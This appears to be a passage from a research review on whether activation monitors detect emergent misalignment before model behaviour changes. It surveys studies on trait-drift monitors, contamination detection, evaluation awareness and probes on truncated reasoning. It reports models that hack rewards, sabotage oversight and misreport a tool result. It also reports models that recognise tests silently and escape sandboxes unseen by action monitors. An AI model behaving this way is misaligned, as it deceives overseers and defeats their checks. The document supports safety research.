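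Something similar happened with reward hacking, where a model exploits a flaw in how its work is scored. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of cheating on software tests. The model scored zero on their main misalignment test, yet its toxic persona feature was more active than in a model trained on honest solutions. They call this suggestive evidence of an early warning. But the model also did noticeably worse on tests of deception and willingness to sabotage oversight, so its behaviour had already changed in ways the main test did not detect.

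The feature also had advantages that it would lack in an audit. Wang and colleagues chose it because it controlled the kind of misalignment they already knew about. When they ranked features using only the training examples, without the test prompts, the toxic persona feature came 58th. An auditor working down that list might well stop at a feature for toxic characters, but only after reading through 57 others. The feature was also not very active in models fine-tuned on answers written by people, although some of these models gave bad answers and became incoherent. Wang and colleagues think this is a different effect from emergent misalignment. If they are right, the feature's low activation was correct, but it also gave no warning of those bad answers.

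### The narrow skill comes first

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) describes fine-tuning runs of 40 steps on insecure code, with a checkpoint every five steps. It reports that, on average, models had completed 93 per cent of their learning of the coding task by the last checkpoint before broad misalignment appeared. A developer who tested behaviour at each checkpoint could have stopped training there.

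An activation monitor can easily appear to predict broad misalignment. A model that has learned to write insecure code must have changed internally, so almost any measure of internal change will rise before broad misalignment does.

Some researchers have looked for a sudden turn in the path of the weights instead. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tested this with a model that they trained on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At each step t they compared the direction back to the weights v five steps earlier with the direction on to the weights five steps later:

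turn(t) = cosine similarity of (vₜ₋₅ − vₜ) and (vₜ₊₅ − vₜ).

The measure is −1 for a straight path and +1 for a complete reversal. It spiked at about step 200 of the first risky phase, but not in the later phases. Changes in the weights did not reliably coincide with misaligned behaviour.

Rao and colleagues also found that behaviour can be misleading. Forty examples of safe advice seemed to cure the model and protect it against the second round of risky advice, but the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the team made the lengths similar, the apparent protection disappeared and the model became misaligned again.

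### Seven traits at every checkpoint

Nghiem and colleagues provide the most thorough comparison of activations and behaviour during training. Their monitor works as follows:

1. Choose seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each, write five instructions to show the trait and five to show its opposite.
2. Before fine-tuning, combine each instruction with 30 questions, record the activations at the last token of the prompt, at one layer, and calculate the trait's mean-difference direction.
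3. At every tenth training step, project the checkpoint's average activations on the 115 neutral prompts onto the seven directions.
4. Subtract the values from before fine-tuning, then divide by the size of the original average activation. The resulting seven numbers are the checkpoint's drift vector.
5. Give the drift vector to a regressor, a formula fitted to earlier training runs, which predicts the share of the checkpoint's answers that are misaligned. Raise an alarm if the prediction exceeds 6 per cent.

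Their main regressor is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. They fitted one for each of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using fine-tuning runs on insecure code, bad medical advice, a mixture with some harmful requests, and ordinary mathematics. They tested the forests on 36 runs with three other data sets. They counted a checkpoint as dangerous if more than 6 per cent of its scored answers were misaligned.

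The monitor missed 4 of the 217 dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 5 of the 251 safe ones. The table compares it with some alternatives.

| Measurement | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False positive rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven traits | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
| Persona vector for evil | 3.7% | 25.5% | 0.939 |
| Size of weight changes in each layer | 17.1% | 10.8% | 0.937 |
| Main direction of drift | 18.9% | 4.8% | 0.939 |
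| Size of activation drift | 24.0% | 2.0% | 0.959 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 31.8% | 19.9% | 0.873 |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% | 0.763 |

The "main direction of drift" is the combination of the seven traits along which runs differed most. It accounts for 78.6 per cent of the variation, and moving along it means less harmlessness and helpfulness and more power-seeking. Distance along this direction is not enough to predict how often a run gives misaligned answers. Two LLaMA runs had drifted equally far but differed in their other trait scores, and one gave misaligned answers 4.0 per cent of the time and the other 29.2 per cent.

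The choice of directions matters. With seven unrelated traits, such as humour and formality, the random forest missed 36.9 per cent of dangerous checkpoints, and with seven random directions it missed 43.9 per cent. Seven directions may not be necessary, since honesty alone missed only 2.8 per cent.

The size of activation drift did better than its miss rate suggests. Its AUROC of 0.959 means that it ranked checkpoints nearly as well as the seven traits did, so a lower threshold might have caught many of the checkpoints it missed, though with more false alarms. The table also lacks a strong output statistic. Training loss is computed from the model's token probabilities, but only on the training data, where it falls as the model learns, regardless of whether what it learns is good or bad. A fairer comparison would use the divergence between the old and new models' next-token probabilities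 on the 115 neutral prompts.

The three test data sets were not used to fit the monitor, but their faults were similar to those in the fitting data. Only two of the three made the models dangerous, and both consist of bad advice, some of it medical. When Nghiem and colleagues left bad medical advice out of the fitting data and tested the monitor on it, the monitor missed 85 per cent of LLaMA's dangerous checkpoints and all of Qwen's and Gemma's.

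This failure seems to come mainly from a shortage of dangerous examples. In another test, the team removed every data set of harmful advice from the fitting data and added a data set of stories endorsing reckless sports. The monitor then missed 7.6 per cent of dangerous checkpoints in the advice runs. Without the sports stories it missed 68 per cent, and the fitting data for Qwen and Gemma contained no dangerous checkpoints. Anyone who uses this monitor must first produce misaligned versions of the model, though apparently they can use a different kind of bad data to do so.

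### When the alarm came

In 24 of the 36 test runs, the rate of misaligned answers eventually passed 6 per cent. The alarm came before that point in 4 runs, at the same checkpoint in 16 and after it in 4. The median lead time was zero and the mean was 0.4 training steps. Nghiem and colleagues conclude that the monitor is useful mainly as a way to screen checkpoints with little compute, because it does not consistently give advance warning.

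The exceptions cluster by model and data set. All four early alarms came in runs on risky financial advice. Three were in LLaMA runs, each one checkpoint early, and the other was in a Qwen run, two checkpoints early. The four late alarms were each one checkpoint late, and three of them were in Gemma runs on subtle misinformation. The regressor more likely predicts slightly too high a rate for some combinations of model and data, and slightly too low a rate for others, than gives real advance warning. If the monitor could sometimes detect misalignment early, it would be odd for that to happen in every LLaMA run on one data set and in none on the other.

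The early alarms also account for all five false positives. A flag on a checkpoint that is still safe counts as a false positive, even if the model becomes dangerous ten steps later. A monitor that always gave 20 steps' warning would therefore have a higher false positive rate than this one.

A regressor fitted to predict current behaviour is unlikely to signal a change before it happens. If its predictions were perfect, every alarm would come at the checkpoint where behaviour crossed the threshold. The zero lead time therefore does not rule out that the activations contain information about later behaviour. To get advance warning, researchers could fit the regressor to the rate of misaligned answers 20 or 30 steps later and measure how much accuracy it lost.

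The timing is also imprecise. Checkpoints are ten steps apart, so a lead of three or four steps is too short to detect. The behavioural test has only 72 questions, with one answer to each. If all the answers are usable, a checkpoint is classed as safe with four misaligned answers and dangerous with five. A checkpoint with a true misalignment rate of 10 per cent therefore has a 14 per cent chance of being classed as safe. Some of the apparent crossings must be off by at least one checkpoint.

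In one sense activations do shift first, because they begin to drift as soon as training changes the weights. When Nghiem and colleagues trained all of a model's weights instead of a small added set, drift along the main direction had stopped growing by step 10. But drift this early is a useful warning only if it differs from the drift in a harmless run.

### The same prompts with safe answers

To check this, Nghiem and colleagues took the data set of stories about reckless sports and had GPT-4o write a safety-conscious story for each of its prompts. They then fine-tuned each of the four models three times on the reckless stories and three times on the safe ones.

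In LLaMA, the final drift with the safe stories was 72 per cent as large as with the reckless ones, and in Qwen it was 65 per cent as large. An alarm based only on the size of the drift would have had trouble distinguishing the two sets of stories. The seven-trait monitor did much better because it also uses the direction of the drift. For LLaMA, it predicted a misaligned-answer rate of 3.4 per cent after the safe stories, against a measured rate of 0, and 16.3 per cent after the reckless ones, against a measured 22.2 per cent.

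Across all checkpoints in this experiment, the monitor missed 6 of 96 dangerous ones and wrongly flagged 2 of 216 safe ones. Since the prompts were identical, this is good evidence that it responds to harmful content. The monitor did worse on Qwen, which became only mildly misaligned. It missed 4 of Qwen's 8 dangerous checkpoints.

Longer training caused more false alarms. The main runs lasted about 125 steps. In harmless runs of 626 steps on general instructions, an alarm based only on the main direction of drift flagged about 69 per cent of checkpoints. Including the number of training steps in the formula and adding a long harmless run to the fitting data largely fixed this. The new alarm missed no dangerous checkpoints in equally long runs on risky financial advice and wrongly flagged at most 2.8 per cent of the harmless checkpoints for any model. The same kind of formula using all seven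 traits flagged 95 per cent of LLaMA's harmless checkpoints.

### New models and bad starting points

A monitor takes less work to use if it also works on models other than those used to build it. Nghiem and colleagues fitted a random forest on their four smaller models and applied it to two models with 14 billion parameters. On Phi-4 it flagged all 49 dangerous checkpoints and 7.4 per cent of the safe ones. On Qwen 2.5 14B it missed all 55 dangerous checkpoints, even though one of the four smaller models was also a Qwen 2.5. A simpler linear regressor missed 34.5 per cent of them. When they refitted the random forest on the larger Qwen's own training runs, it missed 16.4 per cent.

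The failure was partly due to the threshold. The forest that missed every dangerous checkpoint still had an AUROC of 0.83, but it gave none of them a predicted probability as high as 6 per cent. Rewording the instructions that define the traits had a similar but smaller effect on the original models. AUROC barely changed, but the share of dangerous checkpoints missed rose from 1.8 to 8.8 per cent. Anyone deploying such a monitor would have to test the model's behaviour to find out that the threshold had become wrong.

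The monitor never raised an alarm in nine runs on models that were already misaligned when fine-tuning began. It measures how far a model has moved from its starting point, so it misses a model that starts misaligned and stays that way. Refitting it on such models did not help at the 6 per cent threshold, because it then flagged every checkpoint. The absence of drift is therefore not evidence that a downloaded model is safe after fine-tuning.

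### Contamination at 1 per cent

Parekh makes a much stronger claim for activations. CANARY, the method that filters activation differences with a sparse autoencoder, needs only two forward passes for each prompt and no generated text. Parekh fine-tuned models on medical advice, of which between 1 and 20 per cent was harmful. CANARY separated these models from cleanly fine-tuned ones with an AUROC of 1.000 at every proportion of harmful advice. Parekh reports that generated text showed no warning signs until the proportion reached 7.5 per cent.

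Two controls support the claim that CANARY detects harm specifically. Fine-tuning at the same doses on a harmless legal persona or on random tokens gave an AUROC of about 0.5. When Parekh rewrote the harmful answers in clinical language, the AUROC stayed at 1.000.

The result at 1 per cent comes from Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with only half a billion parameters. At 5 per cent contamination, the AUROC for SmolLM2-1.7B was only about 0.82. Fine-tuning only a few weights added to the Qwen model lowered its AUROC to 0.82 at 2 per cent contamination. An attacker could choose to train this way, though Parekh argues that it also limits how much harm they can implant.

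The text check was much less sensitive than the activation check. It used 30 prompts and amplified generation, which exaggerates whatever fine-tuning changed by adding a multiple of the difference between the two models' token scores. If a contaminated model gave a harmful answer 1 per cent of the time even with this amplification, the chance that all 30 answers would be harmless is 0.99³⁰, or 74 per cent. A tester would need about 300 answers to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one harmful one.

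Parekh's criterion was stricter still. The text check counted as a detection only if more than 5 per cent of the answers were harmful, which meant at least two of the 30. A model that gives harmful answers 1 per cent of the time would pass this check 96 per cent of the time, and one that gives them 5 per cent of the time would pass 55 per cent of the time. A model trained on 1 per cent harmful data (a dose of 1 per cent) could give harmful answers much less often than that, or more often. The detailed results for generated text start at a dose of 7.5 per cent, where 4 of the 30 answers were harmful.

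Another of Parekh's experiments seems to conflict with the claim that text shows nothing at low doses. Parekh switched off 16 of the features that CANARY finds in the small Qwen model to test whether they cause the harm, and the share of harmful answers fell from 70 to 10 per cent. That model's contamination rate was 5 per cent, below the supposed limit for detecting anything in text. The prompts or scoring must have differed from those in the text check, but a tester who used this experiment's prompts and scoring would have found the problem easily.

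The perfect scores are also a little puzzling. The gap between contaminated and clean models was 3.28 standard deviations at a dose of 1 per cent, 2.99 at 10 per cent and 3.67 at 20 per cent. If the score measured how much harmful material a model had absorbed, twenty times as much should have made a bigger difference. Parekh also gives a formula for the smallest detectable dose, which assumes that the score does rise in proportion to the dose:

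AUROC = Φ(rc / σ√2),

where r is the dose, c is the rise in score per unit of dose, σ is the standard deviation of the scores and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With Parekh's values for the small Qwen model, c = 25 and σ = 0.59, the formula predicts an AUROC of 0.62 at a dose of 1 per cent. Either these values are wrong or the score does not depend on the dose in the way that the formula assumes.

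Next-token divergence, an output statistic, matched CANARY's score of 0.96 at picking out harmful prompts, although Parekh writes that no output-based method, however sophisticated, could match CANARY's limit. The divergence needs only the same two forward passes and gives a continuous number for each prompt, so 30 prompts provide far more information than 30 answers marked harmful or harmless. Parekh reports it only for ranking prompts. Calculating it on the same prompts for the models with 1 per cent contamination would show whether the activations gave an earlier warning than the outputs.

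## Can activations shift while the answers stay the same?

Almost any fine-tuning shifts a model's activations, even when it does no harm, so it is more useful to ask whether activations can reveal a harmful change that the answers don't show. In an experiment from October 2026, a model's activations had moved most of the way towards those of a clearly misaligned version while its answers still looked normal. The answers looked normal only because the model reasoned before giving them, and with its reasoning switched off, they showed the problem too. A model that recognises a test without mentioning it is harder to check, because testers have no comparable setting to switch off.

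### Medical advice in measured doses

In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned two small open-weight models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, on medical advice. Only Qwen has a reasoning phase, in which it can write out its reasoning before it answers. The training sets all contained the same 6,000 questions and differed only in the share of answers that were subtly harmful, which ranged from 0 to 100 per cent.

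The main behavioural test measured self-interest with 30 questions, each in six wordings, about whether the model would turn down resources, access or influence that its task did not require. Another 30 questions covered whether the model would accept being stopped or modified, and a further 35 prompts were plainly harmful requests. A separate language model labelled each answer as aligned or not. Kaplan defines drift as the change in the percentage of aligned answers compared with the same model fine-tuned only on correct advice. This comparison separates the effect of the harmful content from the effect of fine-tuning in general.

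In a preliminary run covering seven kinds of behaviour, Qwen's overall score did not change detectably after fully harmful training, but its self-interest score fell by about 18 points. Kaplan therefore wrote new self-interest questions for the main experiment.

To measure how much the scores vary by chance, Kaplan had every model answer every question twice. The true difference between the two sets of answers is zero. On self-interest, the measured difference was typically about 3 points, and its 95 per cent confidence interval excluded zero in 2 of 40 cases, the number expected by chance.

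Kaplan also calculated the smallest drift that the test would detect 80 per cent of the time. This is 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for significance at the 5 per cent level plus 0.84 for the 80 per cent chance of detection). The smallest detectable drift was about 3 points for Qwen with reasoning on, and between 6.5 and 11 points for Qwen with reasoning off and for Llama. The test was more precise with reasoning on because nearly all of those answers were aligned, so they varied little. Halving the smallest detectable drift would take four times as many questions.

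### The same weights with reasoning on and off

The table gives self-interest drift in percentage points, the share of harmful answers to 240 new medical questions, and an activation measurement for power-seeking. The activation measurement is a percentage of the shift between the fully correct and fully harmful versions of Qwen.

| Harmful share of training data | Drift, Qwen reasoning on | Drift, Qwen reasoning off | Drift, Llama | Harmful medical answers, Qwen on / off | Power-seeking activations, Qwen |
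|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | not tested | 0% / 8% | 20% |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | not tested | 0% / 25% | 49% |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 | 2% / 42% | 71% |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 | 4% / 51% | 94% |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 | 7% / 54% | 100% |

With reasoning on, the 75 per cent model was indistinguishable from the one trained on correct advice. The 95 per cent interval for its drift was −3.2 to +1.4 points, and a second training run gave a similar result. A different judge, scoring answers from 1 to 7, also found no difference, although 97 per cent of the clean model's answers had the top score. With reasoning off, the share of aligned answers from the same weights was 30 points lower. Llama also became less aligned as the harmful share rose.

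Kaplan used the published code of Nghiem and colleagues to measure how far the activations moved along their seven trait directions. At a harmful share of 75 per cent, the measurements for power-seeking and for self-interest with reasoning off had each moved 71 per cent of the way to their final values.

### What the activations added

Kaplan measured the activations with reasoning off, and Qwen's behaviour had also changed in that setting. The activations and answers therefore appear to conflict only because they come from different settings. Kaplan points out that someone without access to the weights could have found the drift by asking the same questions with reasoning off. The result supports testing a model in several modes at least as much as reading its activations.

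A fairer test of activations, which Kaplan did not run, would record them with reasoning on, just as the answer begins. If they still looked like those of a misaligned model, they would provide a warning that the answers did not. If they had returned to normal, the reasoning would have undone the change for that answer, and the monitor would have nothing to detect.

There is also little sign that the activations gave warning at a lower dose than the best output test. When 25 per cent of the training data was harmful, the power-seeking measurement had moved by 20 per cent of its full shift, but two training runs on identical data differed by 16 per cent. Self-interest drift with reasoning off was too small to detect reliably at that dose. But harmful medical answers had already risen from none to about 19 in 240.

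The harmlessness direction is a better candidate for early warning. It had moved by 23 per cent of its full shift at a dose of 7.5 per cent, and by 54 per cent at a dose of 25 per cent. Two training runs differed by 2 per cent. But its full shift was the smallest of any trait, and the estimate of training noise comes from a single pair of runs. In absolute terms, the movement at 7.5 per cent was no larger than the difference between two runs on power-seeking. Kaplan does not report behaviour with reasoning off at that dose, so it is unclear whether the answers had also changed.

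At a dose of 75 per cent, power-seeking activations in Llama had reached 94 per cent of their full shift. Kaplan describes Llama's behaviour as also near its full shift by then, but self-interest drift had reached only 61 per cent of its final value. The activations may have shifted ahead of the drift, but the confidence interval for the drift figure runs from about a third to 86 per cent.

A bigger problem is that correct advice moved the activations too. Fine-tuning Qwen on correct answers alone shifted its power-seeking measurement about twice as much as the harmful content did on top of that. If the full dose of harmful content adds 1 unit, the clean model is 2 units from the original and the 75 per cent model is 2.71 units away. It would be hard to set an alarm that catches the 75 per cent model without also flagging the clean one, unless the developer had a clean version for comparison.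 A developer who suspects a data set may not have a clean copy of it.

With reasoning off, however, the correct-advice model had a refusal rate on harmful requests 31 percentage points lower than the original Qwen's, so part of its activation shift may have reflected a weakening of its safety training.

A much simpler output statistic, how often Qwen reached its token limit without answering, also showed that training had changed the model. This almost never happened before fine-tuning. It happened at least once on 30 per cent of questions after training on correct advice, and on 40 per cent after fully harmful training. The statistic has the same weakness as the activations, since it changed mainly in response to fine-tuning itself.

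### A few sentences of reasoning, or a row of dots

Kaplan next cut off Qwen's reasoning after a fixed number of tokens and made it answer. The table gives self-interest drift, measured against the correct-advice model with the same token limit.

| Reasoning allowed | 75% harmful | 100% harmful |
|---|---|---|
| None | −20.9 | −39.8 |
| 256 tokens | −4.7 | −20.4 |
| 1,024 tokens | −1.7 | −15.6 |
| 4,096 tokens | −4.4 | −16.9 |

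At 75 per cent harmful, 256 tokens of reasoning removed about four-fifths of the drift, even though most of the reasoning was unfinished when Kaplan cut it off. The small drift that remained at 4,096 tokens suggests that the main experiment missed something. In that experiment, Kaplan discarded any response that ran out of tokens and asked the question again, which probably removed some of the worse answers.

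To test whether the content of the reasoning mattered, Kaplan replaced it with 256 tokens of repeated dots or of the sentence "Let me think about this carefully before answering". In this run, drift at 75 per cent harmful was 22.9 points with no reasoning, about 15 with either filler, and 4.7 with the model's own reasoning. The effect of filler is uncertain because it differed statistically from no reasoning in only one of four comparisons. An earlier attempt with meaningful filler, a passage about planning a trip to Kyoto, failed because most of the answers were about the trip.

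Reasoning also made the correct-advice model more aligned, which left less room for a difference to appear, but this explains only part of the result. With reasoning off, training on 75 per cent harmful advice multiplied the odds of a misaligned answer by about 5.3. If it had done the same with reasoning on, misaligned answers would have risen from 3.4 to about 16 per cent, which the test would easily have detected.

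Kaplan offers two further explanations. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may have changed mainly how the model answers when it does not reason. Alternatively, reasoning may restore the effect of the original safety training. Fine-tuning on the same answers with reasoning included would help to tell these apart, because the protection should disappear if the first explanation is right. Whichever is right, the model does not seem to have been concealing bad intentions. In the 75 per cent harmful condition, only 6 of 349 responses combined misaligned reasoning with an aligned answer, although a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its answer.

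Kaplan also tried changing the inputs without training. Placing 100 harmful medical exchanges before each question, as if the original Qwen had written them, caused a large input shift, but self-interest changed by less than 1 point. On 75 per cent of questions, the model's reasoning mentioned being tested, compared with 11 to 15 per cent for the original model and those fine-tuned on medical advice. Qwen may have answered well partly because it suspected a test. However, among the ordinary self-interest questions, the ones that looked most like tests showed about as much drift as the others.

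### Recognising a test without saying so

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its test results will overstate how well it behaves in use. Developers usually measure evaluation awareness by having another model search the chain of thought for remarks such as "this looks like a test". This method misses any recognition that the model does not write down.

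*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites an example from the UK AI Security Institute. When the institute questioned models after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5 per cent of the time, up from 12.5 per cent for Opus 4.5. But the rate of spontaneous mentions of being tested fell from 11.0 to 2.3 per cent. Someone who counted only these mentions would have concluded that the newer model noticed fewer tests.

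Written reasoning is becoming less informative in other ways too. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported for the institute, in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes without writing any working, compared with a limit of about 6 minutes for earlier models. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" for GPT-6 Astra, according to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought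 Monitorability* (2026).

Monitors that read only actions also miss some escapes. In the institute's least protected simulated sandbox, 45 per cent of Claude Mythos 5.2's escape attempts succeeded without setting off such a monitor, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. The 45 per cent figure excludes the 64 per cent of runs in which the model refused to try, and the institute tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off.

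A model that solves a problem without writing out its steps must still do the computation in its activations. It is hard to read an unstated thought from several thousand numbers without already knowing what to look for.

### Turning activations into text

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a method from Anthropic that translates activations into ordinary prose. It uses two models, both made from copies of the model under study:

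1. The verbalizer receives the activations from one token at one layer, inserted where a word would normally go, and writes a description of a few short paragraphs.
2. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to rebuild the original activations.
3. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that make the reconstruction more accurate, while the reconstructor learns to reduce its own error.

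The team scores a reconstruction by the share of variance it explains, which is 1 minus the average squared error divided by the variance of the activations. If the variance is 10 and the error is 3, the score is 0.7. The autoencoders in the paper scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

This reward could lead the two models to develop a private code. To keep the descriptions readable, the team first trained both models on summaries written by another Claude model, then penalised the verbalizer for moving too far from its starting point. Shuffling the points in a description or translating it into French lowered the score only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

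The descriptions are often wrong about details. For a text about Korean historical records, the verbalizer's description included a source that the text never mentioned. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than specific ones, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more reliable than those that did not. These claims could be checked against the text. Claims about what the model believes cannot be checked directly and could be less accurate.

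### What the Opus 4.6 audit found

Anthropic used the method before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, and looked for independent evidence to support the descriptions. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one transcript, the descriptions referred to a Russian-speaking user well before the answer began, and even before the prompt mentioned vodka. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" did not stop the model answering in Russian. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in its original language, and later found such examples in the data.

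In another case, testers set an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491, but rigged the model's code execution tool to return 492. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer in advance and relied on that instead of the tool's result. A separate method, which estimates how sparse autoencoder features affect an answer, supported this. References to deception appeared only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the team concluded that it had registered the discrepancy without planning to deceive. A text monitor with access to the tool's output could have caught the misreport, but could not have explained why the model made it.

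Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for unstated evaluation awareness by taking 50 random tokens from each response and having a model grade the 50 descriptions. They counted a transcript as aware if any description referred to a test. More than 5 per cent of transcripts counted as aware on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model's text never mentioned being tested.

The 5 per cent cut-off came from ordinary coding sessions, where the method flagged 2 of 50 transcripts, both about designing evaluations. With so few sessions, the true rate could be as high as about 14 per cent. Small grading errors also add up, because one flagged description out of 50 is enough to flag a transcript. If the grader wrongly flagged one description in 1,000, it would wrongly flag about 5 per cent of transcripts.

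The team made three checks:

- The method flagged transcripts from evaluations more often than transcripts from real use.
- Rewriting test questions to look more realistic lowered the measured awareness, or left it unchanged, on all 11 evaluations they tried.
- Adding a direction for evaluation awareness to the activations raised the measurement on all six evaluations in the test, and subtracting it lowered the measurement.

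The prompts differed in the first two checks, so the descriptions might have reflected how much each text resembled a test rather than what the model believed about its situation. The grader's instructions were meant to exclude descriptions of mere format, but that distinction is hard to draw when a description says "GPQA-style question", which refers to a well-known science test. The third check is stronger because it used the same prompts throughout.

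The method also missed awareness that was plain in the text. In a scenario that gives Opus 4.6 an opportunity for blackmail, its responses expressed suspicion of a test more often than the descriptions did. Sampling 50 random tokens from a long response could easily skip the relevant passage, but even descriptions of tokens right next to the written suspicion did not mention it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the measurement to compare evaluations rather than to estimate how strongly a model believes it is being tested.

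The team acknowledges that asking the model afterwards might also work, as it did for the UK AI Security Institute. A follow-up question may prompt the model to notice clues it missed while answering, and it depends on an honest reply. But it takes much less compute than the verbalizer, which writes about 500 tokens for every token it describes. The team therefore considers it impractical to use the verbalizer on more than about 10,000 tokens of a transcript.

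### A model that marks its suspicions

None of these checks can show whether the model recognised a test in a particular conversation. Donnelly and colleagues tried to solve this by building a model organism that marks the conversations it believes are tests. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on 164,470 invented documents about a family of models that put the symbol § in their answers whenever they believe someone is evaluating them. They then trained it to stop discussing evaluations in its reasoning while still using the symbol.

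How often the model used the symbol § depended strongly on what the system prompt said about testing. When the prompt identified the model as a member of the invented family but did not say whether it was being tested, § appeared in 5.0 per cent of answers to HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. The rate rose to 94.3 per cent when the prompt also said the model was being evaluated. When the prompt said it was not, the rate fell below 1 per cent on every data set in the comparison.

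Without such a statement, the model mostly marked questions that looked like exam questions. It used § in 99.7 per cent of answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. Its use of the symbol tended to match the original Qwen's remarks about test-like questions, but not Qwen's remarks that someone might be testing its intentions. The organism is therefore a better model of recognising an exam than of recognising a safety test.

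The team tried to predict the symbol from activations recorded before it appeared. They used ten linear probes, activation oracles and the Jacobian lens, which estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce. They built all of these on the original Qwen so that none could learn what § meant. The table gives AUROCs for the best version of each method, measured at the token just before the reasoning starts. WildChat consists of real chatbot conversations, and the other three data sets are tests.

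| Data set | Best probe | Jacobian lens | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 0.794 | 0.821 | 0.562 |
| BBH | 0.850 | 0.777 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.512 | 0.657 | 0.702 |
| Triggers | 0.527 | 0.516 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.661 | 0.717 | 0.632 |

Even these modest medians are inflated, because the team picked the best probe and position after seeing the scores. In the BBH results, every prompt began with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicted the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973. An input monitor using only that word would therefore have outperformed every activation method in the table.

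The activations may have contained the information despite the low scores. The model might have recognised some tests only later in its reasoning, although the probes did no better at that stage on WildChat or Triggers. The extra training may also have changed how the model represents evaluations, so that detectors built on the original Qwen no longer fitted it. A probe trained on the symbol might well score higher, but nobody could build one for an ordinary model, which has no symbol to supply the labels.

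Donnelly and colleagues did not test natural language autoencoders, so their result does not contradict Anthropic's. The studies also differed in that Anthropic compared rates between groups of transcripts, while the model organism test required judging each transcript. If scores are normally distributed with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.661 means that the averages for aware and unaware transcripts are about 0.59 standard deviations apart. With 100 transcripts of each kind, that difference would be about four standard errors. A measurement can therefore show that a model recognises one evaluation more often than another, yet be unreliable for judging a single transcript.

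Anthropic now reports group rates of this kind for new models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's internal readings linked suspicion of a test to a concrete choice in 43 per cent of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36 per cent for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that the company says little about whether this suspicion made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. One way to find out would be to suppress the awareness by steering the activations, then compare the model's behaviour with and without steering on the same tests.

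## While a model is answering, do activations give warning before the text does?

During fine-tuning, activation alarms mostly came at the same checkpoint as the change in behaviour. Within a single response, there may be more opportunity for early warning. Kaplan found that 256 tokens of reasoning could change whether an answer was aligned, so the outcome isn't always settled when the model starts to write. A monitor that predicted a bad answer partway through the reasoning would let an operator stop the response before the model gave that answer.

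Probes can often make this prediction. But two studies that used probes throughout harmful or reward-hacking responses did not run a text monitor on the same unfinished text, so they cannot show whether the activations gave warning before the text did.

### Harmful requests and shortened reasoning

In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach gave harmful requests to five open-weight reasoning models. Fine-tuning on reasoning problems had weakened these models' safety training, so they refused only some of the requests. The experiment went as follows:

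1. Let the model reason about a request, such as how to smuggle drugs across a border, up to a fixed number of tokens.
2. Cut the reasoning after the first sentence, then after the second, and so on, and make the model answer from each shortened version.
3. Use an automatic judge to label each answer safe or unsafe. A safe answer refuses or gives no useful help.
4. Record the last layer's activations at the end of each sentence, reduce them to 50 numbers, and train a logistic probe to predict the label.

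With a limit of 500 tokens, the researchers generated about 10,000 pairs of reasoning and answer for each model from the 313 requests in the StrongReject benchmark. They tested the probe on requests that were not in its training data.

Their main score was F1, which combines precision (the share of answers predicted safe that really are safe) with recall (here, of safe answers):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

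The table gives monitors' F1 scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, for the model s1.1-7B on three benchmarks. ModernBERT is a text classifier that the researchers fine-tuned for the task. Only about 27 per cent of the model's answers to StrongReject were safe, so a monitor that called every answer safe would have a precision of 27 per cent, a recall of 100 per cent and an F1 of 42.5.

| Monitor | StrongReject | SORRY-Bench | HarmBench |
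|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 69.1 | 71.1 | 73.7 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 52.1 | 50.9 | 55.0 |
| Benchmark's classifier for harmful text | 51.8 | 52.0 | 58.7 |
| ModernBERT | 43.6 | 31.9 | 65.0 |
| Calling every answer safe | 42.5 | 39.2 | 49.7 |

Seven computer science graduate students also tried the task on 60 examples. The average F1 was 52 for those who had seen 100 labelled examples and 57 for those who had seen none. In interviews, the students said they relied on cues such as the length of the reasoning, which turned out to be misleading. A probe trained on the same 100 examples beat both groups.

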